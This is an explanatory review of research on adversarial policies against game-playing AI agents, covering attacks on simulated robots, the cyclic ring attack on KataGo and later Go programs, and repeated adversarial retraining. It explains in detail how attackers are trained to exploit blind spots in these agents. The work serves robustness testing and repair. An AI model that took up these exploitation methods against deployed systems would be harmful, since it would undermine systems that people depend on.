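Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that another team had trained and released for four games in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid robot runs for a finish line while another tries to block it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a robot wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged robots. Each agent receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints.

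The victims had learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many. They had black-box access to the victim and could play it without limit. Their only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The researchers trained five attackers against each victim and kept the best.

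| Game | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Lay contorted on the ground | Won 86% of games; a normal blocker won 47% |
| Kick and Defend | Never stood up | Won more often than normal opponents against the median victim |
| Sumo Humans | Knelt in the centre of the ring | One victim fell over in 88% of games; the attackers won 62% and 45% against the other two, less than normal opponents did |

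In You Shall Not Pass, the runner fell over without the attacker ever touching it. A competent runner would have gone past.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse these victims by pitting them against one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so the attackers' postures worked because training had selected them. The evidence from Kick and Defend is less convincing, because the random and limp opponents won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of those games.

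The sumo result also depends on a change to the rules. In the original game, a robot that fell before its opponent touched it got a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss, so that an attacker could win without contact. The victims had trained under the original rule, which punished such falls less.

### The masking test

An attacker on the ground might still win by getting in the way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by masking the victim, which means replacing the opponent's joint positions in its input with fixed values from a typical starting position. The masked victim acts as if its opponent never moves. They then replayed You Shall Not Pass with the same opponents:

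| Opponent | Wins against the normal victim | Wins against the masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | About 1% |

Hiding the opponent's position from the victim makes the victim worse against a normal blocker but almost perfect against the attacker. The attacker must therefore have won through the effect of its posture on the victim's network, because hiding its position should have helped it if it had won by obstruction.

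Masking is a good way to diagnose the weakness but a poor defence, because the masked runner loses most of its games to a normal blocker. Nobody trained a new attacker against the masked runner, either. Such an attacker could no longer confuse the runner with its posture, but it might learn to trip the runner.

The researchers also recorded the victim's activations, the 128 intermediate numbers its network calculates between receiving an input and choosing an action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations against one normal opponent, then measured how well it fitted the activations against others. The attackers caused the most unusual activations, but the opponent that moved at random caused activations almost as unusual, and it hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to make the victim fail. An alarm based on them would also be unreliable,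 since some normal opponents in Sumo Humans caused activations as unusual as the random one did.

The attack was much less effective in Sumo Ants. An ant's joint positions take up 15 of the numbers its opponent receives, compared with 24 for a humanoid. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker who controls more of the victim's input has more ways to confuse it. Their explanation may be right, but a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

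Finally, they retrained the runner against its attacker, and the attacker's win rate fell to about 10 per cent. But the retrained runner had lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly fixed this, although the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games, about ten points more than before any retraining. New attackers then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. These attackers won by lying where the runner would trip over them, which suggests that retraining had removed the original confusion but left a more ordinary weakness.

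### Were the victims too weak to matter?

Wang and colleagues later described the victims in this line of work as "subhuman". They added that an attacker in these robot games can often win by slightly changing the victim's actions, since one misplaced foot is enough to make it fall. On this view, the attacks showed that clumsy robots are easy to unbalance, and a system that had really mastered its task might not have this weakness.

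Gleave and colleagues could reply that their victims were among the best available at the time, beat a range of normal opponents and had trained by self-play, which many people expected to make them robust. That is a good defence of the experiment, but it does not show how a much more skilled victim would fare. The later defeat of KataGo showed that at least one superhuman system was vulnerable too.

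### When the attacker fails to learn

An attacker rewarded only for winning can get stuck, as apparently happened to the one that Timbers and colleagues trained against the later chess programs. Even an attacker that wins may converge on a mediocre method, and the tester will then underestimate the weakness.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, gave their attackers more guidance. They had the language model GPT-4o write four reward formulas for each game. A sumo formula, for example, might include a bonus for unbalancing the opponent and a penalty for leaning over. They trained an attacker briefly on each formula, then GPT-4o chose the best formula and wrote four more, for four rounds in all. The researchers then identified the moments at which a random action would most hurt the victim's performance, and gave the attacker an extra reward for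 provoking unusual actions at those moments.

| Game | Attacker rewarded only for winning | Attacker with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 91% |

A tester who had tried only the simpler attack would have underestimated each weakness by 23 to 34 percentage points. But that attack is supposed to be the one Gleave and colleagues used, and in You Shall Not Pass it won 86 per cent of games for them and only 51 per cent for Jiang and colleagues, whose improved version merely matched the 86 per cent. Jiang and colleagues may have used different victims, or tuned the older method less carefully than its inventors, who tried 100 combinations of training settings. An attacker's win rate can therefore depend on the testers' skill and effort as well as on the victim.

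This makes improvement over time hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes attacks on successive versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers gained about 1.0 units a round against a version with 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. Solly probably became less exploitable, but the gains would also have fallen if its remaining flaws had merely become too hard for this kind of attacker to find.

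Training several attackers and keeping the strongest result is a sensible precaution. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, trained ten attackers from each seat against every frozen program and tested each attacker over 100,000 games. They warn that their results are lower bounds on exploitability and should be compared only with results from the same budget. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) bases its estimates on the best of three learning methods. The other two came within about 6 per cent of it, which is reassuring, although all three could miss the same weakness.

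A tester can also have a copy of the victim play against the victim and compare its score with the attacker's. The copy is a possible attacker, so the best possible attacker must score at least as well. An attacker that scores worse than the copy has not been trained well enough, and its failure is not evidence that the victim is robust.

### When the attacker sabotages the game

Gleave and colleagues restricted their experiments to competitive games because an attacker in such a game can harm the victim only by doing well itself. In a cooperative game, the two share a score, so an attacker whose only aim is to lower it can refuse to cooperate, which makes every victim look equally bad. Driving presents a similar problem, since even a perfect driver may be unable to avoid someone who is determined to crash.

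*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) proposes ruling out sabotage by requiring the attacker to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one partner it could have. An attacker that blocks the only exit from a kitchen fails this requirement, because blocking the exit is not the best way to score with any partner. In a competitive game, the requirement changes nothing, since an attacker that beats the victim as thoroughly as possible is already a best response to that victim.

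To enforce the requirement, the researchers add a practice partner called a manipulator. They train the attacker only to score well with the manipulator, and they train the manipulator to steer the attacker towards habits that will work badly with the victim. The manipulator does this by calculating how its own behaviour will change what the attacker learns next. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the attacker with the victim.

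They tried this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a cramped kitchen. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the attacker. The victim had learned to expect the two cooks to move around each other clockwise, and the attacker moved counterclockwise. Counterclockwise is just as sensible, and a new human partner could easily choose it, so this weakness is much more useful to find than one that appears only when a partner refuses to cook.

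Lauffer and colleagues also compared three attacks in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. The plain attacker collected no coins, so every victim scored zero. A rational attacker that aimed to lower the score barely hurt a victim trained by self-play, which scored 0.96 compared with 0.98 in training. The same victim scored only 0.16 with another rational attacker, which aimed for the largest gap between the victim's score and the score a different partner could get with the attacker. A tester using only the first rational attacker would have concluded that the victim had almost no weaknesses.

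Choosing the reward is also difficult when the attacker does not know what the victim is trying to achieve. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attackers that are neither opponents nor partners of the victim, and builds their reward from a weighted list of ways the victim could fail. This method is practical, but it directs the search towards failures that somebody has already thought of.

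### When the copy differs from the real system

An attacker often has to practise on a copy of the victim. An exact copy, such as a downloaded program, causes no problem. Otherwise the attacker must build a substitute, either by training a new system for the same task or by imitating the victim's recorded behaviour, as *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The attack must then transfer, meaning it must also work on the real system. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), the substitute learns by imitation, using only what the victims observed and how they acted. Both papers concern attackers who tamper with the victims' input, but an opponent limited to legal play faces the same problem.

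Small differences between the opponent an attacker prepares for and the one it faces can greatly reduce its success. An early attack on KataGo won 88 per cent of games when it simulated the victim's search exactly, but 15 per cent when it assumed that the victim did not search. However, the attackers that Gleave and colleagues trained against retrained runners also beat the original runner.

A successful transfer is good evidence of a weakness that both systems share, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker with a better copy might succeed. Testers who own the system can avoid this problem by attacking the deployed version itself, with the same settings and rules.

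### Taking away the victim's options

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker that removes legal actions before the victim chooses, for instance by making it impossible to raise in a certain poker situation. A broken motor or a withdrawn software function could have the same effect on a deployed system.

In Kujur's largest version of Leduc poker, which had 40 cards, a trained program normally lost 0.09 a hand. Removing actions at random increased its loss to 0.63, while the trained attacker increased it to 3.00. Part of this difference may come from how often each attacker intervened. In the standard six-card game, where Kujur had both attackers intervene in the same number of situations, the program lost 1.03 a hand to random removal and 2.32 to the trained attacker. An attacker that could not see the victim's private card did more damage than random removal, but less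 than one that could.

The victims did not recover when they trained for longer with the actions missing. Kujur treats this as evidence of a serious vulnerability, but it could also mean that nobody could play well without those actions. A player who cannot fold or raise at the critical moment will lose money however robust their strategy is. To distinguish a flaw in the victim from an impossible task, a tester would need to know how well the best possible strategy does with the same actions missing. The experiment is more useful for deciding which functions a system most needs to protect than for judging whether its strategy is robust.

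### Searching for hard situations

A tester can also look for weaknesses without training an attacker, by changing the system's starting situation. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* with TiZero, a program that plays simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and easily outperformed earlier programs.

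The researchers placed the players and the ball at random, then repeatedly made small random changes to the most promising positions. They scored each position by an estimate of regret, which is how much better another policy would have done there:

estimated regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

T is TiZero and R is a reference policy, either one of 48 versions saved during TiZero's training or one of three simple built-in bots. V is 1 if the first-named side scores the next goal, −1 if the other side does, and 0 if neither scores within a short time limit. Positive regret means the reference policy did better against TiZero than TiZero did against itself. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas and kept the worst position it found for each area and reference policy, to cover many kinds of mistake.

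TiZero did better than the reference policies on average when play started from random positions. But in about 90 per cent of the positions that the search selected, a supposedly weaker policy did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them.

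Some of the measured gaps are probably due to luck, because the search kept the highest of many estimates, each based on only four repetitions. The own goals and offside passes are harder to dismiss as luck, since they are visible on video and the reference policies avoided them from the same positions.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five such search methods with plain random testing. The programs tested drove a car up a hill, walked on two legs or drove through simulated city traffic. Random testing found failures about as well as many of the specialised methods on the simple tasks, but guided search was more important on the complex ones. The method that found the most failures found less varied ones, so a count of failures can overstate how much a search has covered.

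Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a separately trained program could complete the task from the same starting point. This excludes impossible situations, such as a crash that no driver could have avoided. It also excludes possible situations that are too hard for the second program, so the count may be too low.

These searches don't depend on an attacker being able to learn, and they can be much quicker than training one. However, the tester sets up the starting situation, which a real opponent may be unable to create. Samvelyan and colleagues did not show that a football team could steer TiZero into the worst positions during a full match. A tester could check this by training an attacker from the kick-off and rewarding it for reaching those positions.

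## The attack on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues could not simply repeat the robot experiments on KataGo. A Go program that starts with random weights loses every game to a strong opponent, so it has no wins to learn from. KataGo also looks ahead, unlike the simulated robots. Wang and colleagues still froze the victim and aimed to beat only that victim, but they trained the attacker with a modified version of KataGo's own method.

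### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learns from games against itself. The attacker, which Wang and colleagues call the adversary, learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and only from positions where it was the adversary's turn. Training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it. The adversary's network was small and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. It started with random weights because gray-box access ruled out copying KataGo's, and because a copy might have become only a slightly stronger Go player.

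The adversary also needed a different kind of tree search. An ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network, as if the program were playing itself, so it undervalues traps. If a move loses to a good reply but wins when the opponent misses the threat, a search that predicts the good reply will reject the move, even if this particular opponent would never find that reply.

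Adversarial tree search fixes this by using each side's own network for its turns. On the adversary's turns, it chooses branches much as KataGo does. On KataGo's turns, it picks a reply at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's network. If that network gives the good reply a probability of 2 per cent, the search follows the bad replies 98 per cent of the time and gives the trap a high value.

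This method exactly predicts how KataGo plays without search. It is less accurate when KataGo searches, because the search may reveal threats that the network misses. Wang and colleagues built a more accurate version that runs KataGo's whole search at each of its simulated turns, but it requires far more computation. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, an adversary that examined 600 positions a move would need about 2.5 million visits for each of its own moves. They mostly used the less accurate version, with 600 visits.

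The researchers trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents so that it would win some games early on. KataGo's developers had published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against a weak one and move to the next after winning more than half its games. It also learned from the games it lost, because it was trained with KataGo's method, which has the network predict details such as who will own each point at the end.

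### Tricking KataGo into passing

The first successful adversary took 20.4 days of computing on a V100 GPU to train, 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo played without search. The adversary takes one corner, lets KataGo have the rest of the board, and puts a few stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes instead of capturing them, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

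The trick resembles the one that Timbers and colleagues found, and it too works only under automatic scoring. The Tromp–Taylor rules award an empty area to a player only if the area touches none of the opponent's stones, so the stray stones leave most of KataGo's territory belonging to nobody, while the adversary's corner counts in full. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of the 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined. After its last move, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent and predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

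This adversary plays Go very badly. Tony Wang, the novice on the team, beat it by 314.5 and 253.5 points, according to *Human games*. Exploiting the flaw also takes little skill. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed when passing would win.

Many Go players dismissed the result as a technicality. Several commenters in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that KataGo had played sensibly by human standards and lost only because of a scoring rule made for computers. One thought KataGo deserved congratulations for doing what its human users would want.

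Tony Wang replied that KataGo had trained under these rules. Its network takes the rules as input, and the team had switched off the optional features that make it pass early for human opponents' convenience. KataGo's version of the rules does remove some dead stones automatically, but only from territory so secure that its owner could keep it while passing every turn. KataGo's territory in these games was not that secure. KataGo stops making these passes when it searches a little, because the search then covers what happens if both sides pass. This is the best evidence that the passes were mistakes.

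The critics were right that the flaw has little practical importance. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), the first version of the paper, reported a win rate above 80 per cent against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. The team later repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won only 8 per cent of games at 16 visits. It could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, and almost everybody who uses KataGo gives it more search than that.

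Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids it from passing until its only legal moves are inside its own completely secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this modified program. The rule barely weakened KataGo, which still won 46 per cent of its games against the original version. However, the rule created a new weakness in positions that contain a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. Both players should leave a seki alone, but a program that cannot pass may have to move there. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the modified program, though it lost to the original.

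### The cyclic attack

The team introduced the rule to keep later adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick, according to its website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It then trained a new adversary from random weights against the modified KataGo. Over 28 stages, the adversary faced ten earlier networks, then the strongest network without search, then that network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits. Training took 2,223 V100 days, or 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2 per cent as many as KataGo had, but the later games needed a lot of computing because KataGo was searching so much.

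A Go expert on the team reviewed games from throughout the adversary's 545 million training steps. At first the adversary had no recognisable, consistent strategy. By about 220 million steps, it was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then distracting it with many small threats nearby. This reliably beat KataGo without search but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. At around 270 million steps, the adversary began mostly targeting groups that formed a ring, but it still did poorly against search until nearly 500 million. A tester who ran out of money at 400 million steps might well have concluded that search made KataGo safe.

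As the adversary improved against strong KataGo networks, it got worse against the weakest one in the curriculum. That network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. A stronger player leaves a group alone when it looks safe, which is normally efficient but can lose the group if the judgement is wrong.

The finished adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the rule against passing:

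| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96% to 98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

The last two samples are small, so the difference between them could be chance. But the adversary still clearly wins more often than it loses at ten million visits, when KataGo examines over 16,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary does.

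The games are rarely close, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap and then either captures a huge group or loses badly. In the sample games that *Adversarial policies in Go* lists at 4,096 visits, the adversary usually won by more than 100 points, and its two losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### One game, move by move

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary played White against the modified KataGo, which used 1,600 visits. KataGo forms a ring by completely surrounding some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, leaving KataGo's stones between two groups of its own.

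1. **Moves 1 to 9.** The adversary plays poor opening moves. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is already above 90 per cent, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
2. **Move 20.** The adversary starts building a small, square group of stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, but it is the bait. Elsewhere the adversary stays near the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre. The team suspects that this makes KataGo more likely to ignore later moves there, because its position looks so strong.
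3. **Move 74.** The adversary begins using the apparently dead stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the upper left. This takes more than 100 moves. Meanwhile KataGo's stones link up around the bait into a ring with no connection to its other groups.
4. **Just before move 189.** KataGo can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Even someone who has played Go for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
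5. **Move 189.** The adversary closes the last way out, and the ring can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot make up for the loss.

The adversary sometimes fails to complete its attack. In all ten of the defeats the expert studied, it had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it had a chance to capture the ring but let KataGo save it, sometimes because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but usually with moves that also made sense as routine ways to finish a won game, so the escapes are not good evidence that KataGo had detected the danger.

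### Nearly certain until it is too late

In games it loses to this attack, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture, and by then KataGo has usually missed its last chance to win. In 25 lost games, the expert found that the last move at which KataGo could still have won came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In another 25 games, in which KataGo had used ten million visits, the average was 8.4.

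The longer gap in the second set suggests how the adversary copes with search. A search of a few thousand positions can find a capture two or three moves away even if the network misjudges the position, because it reaches the capture itself. If the capture is eight moves away, the search must rely for longer on the network's estimates, which rate the ring as safe, so it spends most of its visits on other moves.

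More search does help. The expert chose ten decisive positions, from games against an earlier version of the adversary, in which KataGo had made a mistake at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The team then took five positions from games that the final adversary had won against KataGo at one million visits. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. That is about 100 times as many visits as programs typically use in tournaments against each other, so search alone is not a practical fix.

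### Why KataGo misjudges rings

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 LessWrong post, KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation based on how its network processes the board. KataGo uses a convolutional network. In each layer, a point on the board receives information only from the points next to it, so information from across the board has to pass through many layers to reach it.

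On his account, the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total along its stones. Suppose three stones in a row have two, one and two separate liberties. The total is 2 at the first stone, 3 at the second and 5, the correct count, at the third. This works for any group that branches without looping back on itself. In a ring, the running total returns to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. It might then count ten or fifteen liberties for a ring that has five, making the ring look too safe to need defending.

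To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu thinks it never learned this because large, vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the simpler method nearly always works. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this account is broadly right.

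The post's author doubted that Wu's double-counting theory fully explained the error, since KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that these problems support his theory because they contain no large ring. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement generally disappeared. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though it does not prove that double counting is the reason.

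Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the network's activations. They broke the ring in a position by changing one or two stones, without altering the best move or the safety of any group, and compared the activations before and after. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, whereas earlier layers showed no similar pattern. Those channels did not stand out when the team made an equally small change to a position whose ring was already broken.

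The same channels changed most in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. Layer 26 therefore appears to be involved in the error, but the error may begin earlier, because when the team compared networks from before and after that training, substantial differences first appeared around layer 21. The researchers did not test whether altering the channels improved KataGo's judgement, so the evidence is a correlation from a handful of positions.

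Others attribute the weakness to training. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, told the Financial Times in *Man Beats AI at Go* (2023) that KataGo had probably seen too few games with this tactic. That agrees with Wu's theory, which also depends on rings being rare. A more general criticism is that self-play does not reliably produce strategies that resist exploitation, a point that one critic of the paper's first version called "textbook level material". A program and its copy have the same blind spot, so games between them give little training in setting the trap or avoiding it.

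These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. If rarity is the main problem, adding ring positions to the training games should solve it. If the network's structure makes rings hard to learn, extra training might teach it to handle some rings but not others, and a different kind of network might do better. KataGo's developers added ring positions in December 2022, but Tseng and colleagues later found that new versions of the attack still beat the retrained networks.

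### Other programs share the weakness

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so it must have constantly mispredicted their moves.

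These win rates are low but remarkable for a program that plays like a beginner. On the public server KGS, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a team member pointed out that someone who beat the world's top player in 3.5 per cent of games would rank in about the top 250. The adversary beat both programs by capturing rings.

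The low rates probably reflect the adversary's limitations more than the programs' safety. Wu tested ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. An experienced Go player commenting on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* thought the adversary had memorised particular sequences for setting up a ring. Another program may choose differently among several nearly equal moves, which disrupts the sequence even though the program never detects the danger.

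### A person learns the attack

Human players can adapt when an opponent makes an unexpected move, so they can carry the attack over to other programs more easily. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank according to the Financial Times. He then played without any help from a computer:

| Opponent | Result |
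|---|---|
| JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on KGS | Won 14 of 15 games |
| JBXKata005 with a head start of three, five or nine stones | Won every game |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 games |
| KataGo and Leela Zero, 100,000 visits each | Beat both |

Pelrine captured the ring even in the game he lost to JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that somebody outside the team had set up, but the program was far enough ahead elsewhere to win. The nine-stone result is the most striking because the head start was so large. Pelrine's record against Leela Zero also shows that a tester who relied on running the adversary unchanged would have badly underestimated the program's weakness. The adversary won only 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, though Leela Zero had more search in those games.

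Pelrine first places a small group in the program's area and lets the program surround it. He then loosely surrounds the program's encircling stones and fills their liberties while the program plays elsewhere. He also has to hold enough of the board for the capture to win the game. The method takes some skill at Go, but far less than beating a professional does.

Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is private, and outsiders cannot download its network. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in a public system and then try to exploit it in a private one.

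### Why years of use had not exposed it

In about three years of public use before the attack, players noticed other flaws in Go programs, and KataGo's developers dealt with several by hand. For example, programs often misjudge a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board whose outcome may depend on a stone on the far side. KataGo has separate code that works out ladders and gives the network the result. Its developers also added many variations of one notoriously complicated opening to its training.

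Ladders and openings come up all the time, so users soon notice the programs' mistakes in them. According to Wu, a large ring in danger is so rare that it makes news in the Go world when it happens in a professional game. To create one on purpose, a player has to play badly for 100 moves or more against an opponent who seems to be winning easily. A person who tried this and failed would have little reason to try again, whereas the adversary played a million games and was rewarded only for winning. Wang and colleagues suggest that trained attackers may be an important way to find weaknesses that public use misses.

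### Are these programs superhuman?

The attack started an argument about whether to call KataGo superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues against it because strong human players can beat the best programs. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers, told the Financial Times that "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, also took Pelrine's 14 wins as a warning about the word "superhuman".

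Wang and colleagues use the word "superhuman" in their paper's title. They estimate that KataGo passes the best human players at about 128 visits, and that at 512 visits its Elo rating is more than 600 points above the top player's. They start from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals, assume that it would beat the best human at least 90 per cent of the time, and link it to KataGo through games between programs. This method assumes that results are transitive, which the attack shows can fail. But the assumption is reasonable for opponents who play normally, and the human results are consistent with it. Shin Jin-seo, for instance, wanted a two-stone head start to play KataGo in 2026.

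Some commenters on the post thought the credit for beating KataGo belonged to the computer that found the method. Pelrine used a strategy that had taken a great deal of computing to discover. The post's author compared this to a chess player who studies an opponent with a computer and then wins from memory, which everyone accepts as a real win. A critic replied that the comparison fails if the player can run a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, millions of times to look for a flaw.

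The author answered that any flaw in Carlsen's play could probably be exploited only by another top grandmaster, whereas a much weaker player can learn KataGo's flaw from a verbal explanation and exploit it repeatedly. That distinction seems fair, although nobody can check it, since there is no copy of Carlsen to attack. Carlsen would also change his play after losing to the same trick a few times, while a downloaded copy of KataGo will keep losing to it.

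The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. KataGo plays normal games better than any human, so people can rely on it as a training partner or to analyze those games. But Pelrine would probably beat it using the attack, even if KataGo started with nine extra stones.

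## Test whether a weakness has been repaired

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on the ring-shaped groups that the cyclic attack exploits. A year later, the program no longer lost to the original adversary. But researchers then trained the adversary some more against the repaired program, and the adversary started winning again.

Testing a repair requires a new attack on the repaired system. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, because the attacker develops it after the defence is in place and can tailor it to that defence. Replaying the old attack is still worthwhile, since a repair that doesn't stop it is useless. But stopping the old attack is weak evidence that the repair works, because a small change to the attack may be enough to get around the repair.

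*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, gives a small example. Changing one of KataGo's settings for passing defeats one of their attackers. The researchers don't count this as a repair, because they expect training with the changed setting would have produced a different attacker.

### Three measures of a repair

Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs to Go programs, using their definitions of robustness as measures.

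The test for human robustness involves an imaginary observer who knows how the whole game will go and can hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point. The program fails if that person, without knowing what comes next, would consistently and deliberately do much better. "Deliberately" rules out beginners who happen to save a group by capturing dead stones for no good reason. Every Go program in the study failed. An amateur can defend against the cyclic attacks virtually every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring falls.

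Training-compute robustness is the least computing that anyone would need to train a successful attacker:

C(p) = the minimum computing needed to train an attacker that wins at least a share 1 − p of its games

The attacker isn't allowed more computing per move than the victim. If p is 0.5, the attacker has to win half its games. A copy of the victim would do that, so C(0.5) can't exceed the computing used to train the victim. Any attack that succeeds with less computing lowers this upper limit, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit.

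Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve as it gets more visits. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each victim play a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. A victim has poor inference-compute robustness if it needs more visits to beat the attacker than to beat this copy. All the repaired programs did poorly by this test against their most effective attackers.

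The main results are below. The last column counts all the computing behind each attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built from.

| Repaired network | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
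| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
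| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers used a form of adversarial training to repair the weakness. This method adds attacks, or positions taken from them, to a system's training data. At first, about 0.08 per cent of the games KataGo played against itself started from hand-written positions with a ring in danger. As players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

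The repair cut the original adversary's win rate to 0, but further training against the repaired program raised it to 92 per cent. That training took only 8 per cent of the computing used for the repair. Tseng and colleagues report the 92 per cent in their introduction without a visit count, which makes it hard to interpret because visits can change the win rate a great deal. Against the December 2023 network, for example, the cyclic attacker won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits but only 27 per cent at 65,536.

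In February 2024, David Wu added positions from that attacker to the training data. By May, the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. Anyone who had stopped testing then would have concluded that the repair had worked.

The researchers instead trained a 2023 attacker further, against the May 2024 network. The new version surrounds a bigger, more oblong ring. It won 75 per cent of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536, both far above the 64 visits needed for superhuman play.

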